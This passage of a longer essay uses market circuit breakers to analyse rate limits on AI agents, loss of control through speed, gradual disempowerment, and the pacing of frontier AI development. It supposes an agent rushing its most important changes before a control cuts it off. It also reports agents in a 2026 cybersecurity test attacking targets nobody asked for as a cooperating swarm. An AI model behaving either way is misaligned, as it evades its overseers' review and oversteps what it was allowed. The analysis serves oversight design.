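US exchanges have had market-wide trading halts since 1988. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. Drops of 7% halted the market four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | Close, compared with previous close |
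| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | Recovered to 5.5% down, then fell | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | Recovered somewhat, then fell | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | Restarted lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | Fell further, then rallied | −5.2% |

These figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The working group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm, but it consisted of exchanges and trading firms, so it was partly judging its members' own rules. Its conclusion is about volatility. The halts did not stop the decline, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

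This isn't necessarily a failure, because a pause helps most when the speed itself is causing the harm. In 2010, a temporary shortage of buyers had pushed prices down, and a pause gave buyers time to return. In 2020, investors had real reasons to think companies were worth less, and a 15-minute pause could not change those reasons.

The operators of the exchanges' shared data systems also test market-wide halts four times a year, and the working group wanted every important trading firm to take part in at least one test. Overseers of AI agents could run similar tests fairly cheaply, and would learn how long their own stop orders take to work.

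### When a halt speeds up the selling

A trading halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to slow. Investors who expect the market to close may sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes prices towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published a theoretical model of it in 1994.

The best-known case is China's market-wide circuit breaker, which took effect at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. On both days, the index fell to the second threshold within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the system on the evening of 7 January, after four trading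 days, and said that it had done more harm than good, partly because of the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt.

The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, anyone who still wanted to sell knew that a small further fall would prevent them from selling until the next day. In the US, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second only pauses trading for another 15 minutes. The 2021 working group opposed lowering the first US threshold to 5%, citing the industry's earlier experience with triggers that were too low.

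We can't tell from China's experience how much of the selling the rule caused, because investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Shares rose on the first day without the circuit breaker, but fell much further over the rest of the month. The US halts of 2020 don't all show a magnet effect either. On 16 March, the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, which left almost no time for investors to rush to sell during the trading session, although futures had already fallen to their own limit overnight.

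An AI agent that plans ahead could respond to a limit much as the Chinese investors did. If it can predict that a control will cut off its access after a set amount of change, it has a reason to make the changes that matter most to its goal first, before anyone reviews its work. A control that slows the agent gradually as its changes accumulate would give it less reason to hurry than one that lets it run at full speed and then stops it.

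## Slow harms, many agents and the cost of going slowly

A trading halt protects one market from the programs that trade in it. A broader worry is that AI will speed up events throughout society until people no longer have time to correct anything. Katja Grace and two co-authors set out the reasoning in AI Impacts' 2024 *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future).

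### The argument applied to a whole society

The argument has four premises:

1. AI may make technology and society change very rapidly.
2. Faster change gives people less control, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response.
3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. If people stop choosing the future as it unfolds, it will probably be bad for them.

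"Speed" can mean that AI systems act faster than the people they replace, that new AI systems arrive faster than earlier technologies did, that AI invents other technologies such as weapons faster, or that society changes faster. A rate limit on a deployed agent directly addresses only how fast AI systems act.

There is good evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. In 2026, the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the increase. Hospitals and courts take up new tools at their own pace, so they aren't necessarily changing twice as fast.

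Wiener's point that faster change reduces control over single machines also applies to institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares politics to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, notes that human delays used to leave gaps between model releases that gave people time to test and prepare for each model. He expects those gaps to close once AI fully automates AI research.

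The claim that people might end up with almost no part in events is more speculative. Hammond mentions that extending a straight line through recent release dates gives a new frontier model about every day by January 2027, but he questions whether daily releases would make sense. The trend in release dates is also weak evidence about how much people would still decide.

The last premise depends on what the AI systems in charge would do. If they reliably wanted what people want, the loss of human control might not lead to a bad future. *Being Against Handoverism*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes a dispute among AI developers over whether to let AI take charge. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control with the help of AI monitors. According to the post, even his approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. Mitchell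 and colleagues respond that expecting well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

### Five counterarguments

AI Impacts also lists reasons to doubt the argument, including that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. METR's estimate is evidence against this for AI research, but the doubt is still reasonable for fields where experiments, construction or negotiation take most of the time.

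AI will probably also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. As the bottle factory showed, this helps more with noticing than with deciding or acting. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the race between danger and response as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is how much AI systems can do that matters and C_control is society's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster. However, nobody has an agreed way to measure either quantity. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a widening gap may still leave people with enough control, while a constant one may already be unsafe.

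Another objection is that predicting something as rare as human extinction requires very strong evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that extinction requires its own argument, because people live in many places and some could adapt even after a global disaster. In their main illustration, six transitions lead from a hazard to a permanent catastrophe, including the hazard's spread, the failure of intervention and the failure of recovery. They assign no probabilities, but if each transition had a 50% chance of following the last, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 1.6%. The four premises don't establish that every transition would happen, but a rate limit can still be worthwhile because it also protects against much smaller disasters.

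The argument may also be too broad, since it seems to apply to railways, the telegraph and many other technologies that sped up events but turned out to be manageable. The observation that technology is getting faster is too vague to support a particular limit. To separate dangerous cases from harmless ones, one has to compare the speed of a change with people's response time and safety margin, as the stopping condition does.

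Finally, deliberate steering may never have contributed much to humanity's survival. If so, losing the ability to steer might matter less than it seems. But people would still depend on whatever protected them in the past, and AI could weaken that too.

### Slow change that removes the means of correction

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control without any sudden event. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. Strikes have force because employers need workers. Governments need taxes and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

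If AI does the work instead, people lose this leverage even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. The change may look like success for years, with a growing economy and better public services. Attempts to fix this can also shift the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI companies and pay an income to people who have lost their jobs, but those people would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

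A made-up example shows how dependence undermines a rate limit. A city transfers a fixed share of its work to AI each year and reviews the results annually. It can tolerate a further 10 percentage points of transfer after things start to go wrong. At first, a correction takes one year, because former staff can return. For every 8 points already transferred, it takes a year longer, because the city has to train more people from scratch. The stopping condition, without any run-on, is

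speed × (1 year + delay) < 10 points.

| Points transferred per year | Share already transferred when the condition fails | Years until then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 24% | 12 |
| 1 | 64% | 64 |

In both rows, the city becomes unsafe because its response time grows, even though it never transfers work any faster. At half a percentage point a year, the condition would hold even after the city had transferred all the work, but only if somebody could still train replacements. If that became impossible once half the work had been transferred, the city would reach the point of no return after 100 years instead of 25 or 50. A cap on the total share transferred could prevent this loss, which a rate limit would only postpone.

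The same can happen to one person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a system that can only give advice. Its influence grows as its user stops second-guessing it, so testing before launch whether any single answer could do much harm will miss the eventual danger. Limiting the number of answers per day would not address it either. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise list human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough.

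Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the loss worse, and leave out people who resist, organise and come into conflict over AI, as people have over earlier technologies. People also act on what they expect, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a bank. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the problem and stop it, but they argue that companies would use their growing economic power to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them.

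Recent events give Jedlička some support. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They acted because they expected an acceleration, before one had got out of hand. This makes an unopposed slide less likely. But resistance works best while people still have leverage, and workers whom nobody needs have none when they strike.

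### Many agents and one safety margin

A limit can also fail when every agent obeys it. Suppose that 1,000 agents, run by different companies, draw on the same safety margin, such as the spare capacity of an electricity grid. Each may use up to 1% of the margin per review interval. Together they can use

1,000 × 1% = 1,000%,

or ten times the whole margin. If they act at a steady pace, they exhaust it a tenth of the way through the interval. To prevent this, each agent's limit would have to be below 0.1%, and it would have to fall again whenever somebody started another agent.

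The agents' changes might partly cancel out, as when one agent draws power and another supplies it. If each agent is equally likely to push the grid 1% one way or the other, the typical size of the total (its standard deviation) is

1% × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two of them.

| How the agents behave | Typical total, as a share of the margin |
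| --- | --- |
| Independently (ρ = 0) | 32% |
| With a slight tendency to move together (ρ = 0.1) | 318% |
| All in the same direction (ρ = 1) | 1,000% |

Even a weak correlation makes the total unsafe, and agents that run on the same model may well react to the same event in the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on shared models.

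Agents can also cooperate on purpose. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as a swarm whose members attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. A limit on each agent would do little to restrain such a group, because one agent could continue where another had to stop.

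Somebody therefore has to limit the total, as a fisheries manager does by setting a quota for a whole fleet. AI agents often have no such manager. Different organisations develop the model, build an agent on it and put the agent to work, so each has only part of the responsibility, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. They argue that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve this, and that regulators who check only occasionally lack the tools to intervene. In the grid example, all 1,000 companies could truthfully report that they had kept to their limits.

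### What slowness costs

The most obvious drawback of limiting an AI system's speed is that its benefits arrive later. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, a limit that delays it by six weeks leads to about 1,150 deaths that the treatment would have prevented. An overseer who counts only the harm that a limit prevents will set the limit too low.

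In an emergency, slowness may be the main danger. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a much smaller attack starts with 1,000 infected computers and doubles every hour, while a defensive agent is allowed to clean at most 5,000 computers an hour.

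| Defence starts after | Infected at the start | One hour later | Two hours later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 hours | 8,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |

Under the same cap, a defender that starts after two hours wins, but one that waits another hour for approval loses. The cap's designers could have tested it on small outbreaks and found nothing wrong.

Competition creates a third problem, because a company that limits its agents may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to put firms at a significant disadvantage, and perhaps leave them unable to compete. Likewise, if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say.

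Suppose two companies can each gain 3 by running their agents without a limit, but each company that does so causes expected damage of 2 to itself and 2 to its rival.

| | Rival limits its agents | Rival does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company limits its agents | 0 | −2 |
| Company does not | 1 | −1 |

A company is better off by 1 without a limit, whatever its rival does. But if both companies go without one, both end up at −1 instead of 0. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Hammond thinks AI companies feel trapped in one over the pace of research.

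The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees. In comments that thezvi quotes, he argues that the situation is now so dangerous that it is rational for a company to stop frontier research even if it does so alone, and that stopping would make it easier for others to follow. His point also holds in the invented example if unlimited agents cause damage of 4 to each company instead of 2, because a company then loses 1 by removing its own limit, whatever its rival does. Whether companies need an agreement to limit their agents thus depends on how much of the danger each one creates falls on itself. Irving was discussing research at the leading laboratories, and a firm whose agent mostly endangers strangers has less reason to limit it.

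### Lowering the cost

An overseer can avoid much of the delay by limiting only irreversible acts. An agent could search for new drugs or disconnect infected computers at full speed, but would have to wait before releasing an organism or erasing a disk. This would help the defender in the botnet example, if somebody can reconnect the computers in time. But it does little about gradual dependence, in which no single act is irreversible.

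Common rules would keep less careful competitors from undercutting careful companies. Amodei wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He then wants governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Hammond suggests narrow exemptions from antitrust law. Companies would have to show that they were following the rules, so Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

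Kulveit and colleagues are less optimistic, and expect restrictions on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more a company gains by evading it, and limits do much less if few countries adopt them. The incentive to evade is another reason to restrict only the acts that matter most, since people have less reason to break a rule that sacrifices little value.

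Faster oversight would allow a looser limit with the same protection. Besides AI monitoring tools, Kulveit and colleagues propose faster democratic processes and AI delegates that represent people's interests at the speed of the systems around them. The delegates could shorten the response time considerably, but they could also add to the dependence they are meant to counter, because citizens who leave political judgement to a delegate may gradually lose the ability to tell whether it still represents them.

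### Slowing AI development itself

The large-scale proposal closest to a rate limit applies to the development of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called on 30 November for legislation to slow the most advanced AI work and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. According to WPXI, the company is delaying its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to use the time to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

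Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both men could be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead while barely changing when dangerous systems arrive. The delay is meant to give Anthropic's safety researchers time to work, and the estimate doesn't measure what they achieve in it.

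Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how the wait would affect when superintelligence (ASI) arrives. Lifland instead estimates when AI could fully automate AI research and nearly all white-collar work.

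| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

A short wait before every new model does more than a single six-week delay because its effects add up. The effects are still modest, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence that they are correct because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Amodei hopes that pacing could gain a year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not.

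Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US seeks an agreement with China. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the US lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would get ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would still object if every relevant country took part.

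A development pause would also affect growth differently from a limit on deployed agents. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing AI could drive years of growth even if frontier development stopped, given enough data centres. A strict limit on what existing agents may do could hold back that growth.

Pacing development limits how quickly AI systems gain new capabilities, but agents already at work, like the control program in the bottle factory, can act as fast as before. The waiting period is closer to a rate limit because it restricts what a new model may do while people study it, but it covers only AI research. A company could comply with the waiting period and still let the model's predecessor run a power grid with no limit on how fast it acts.
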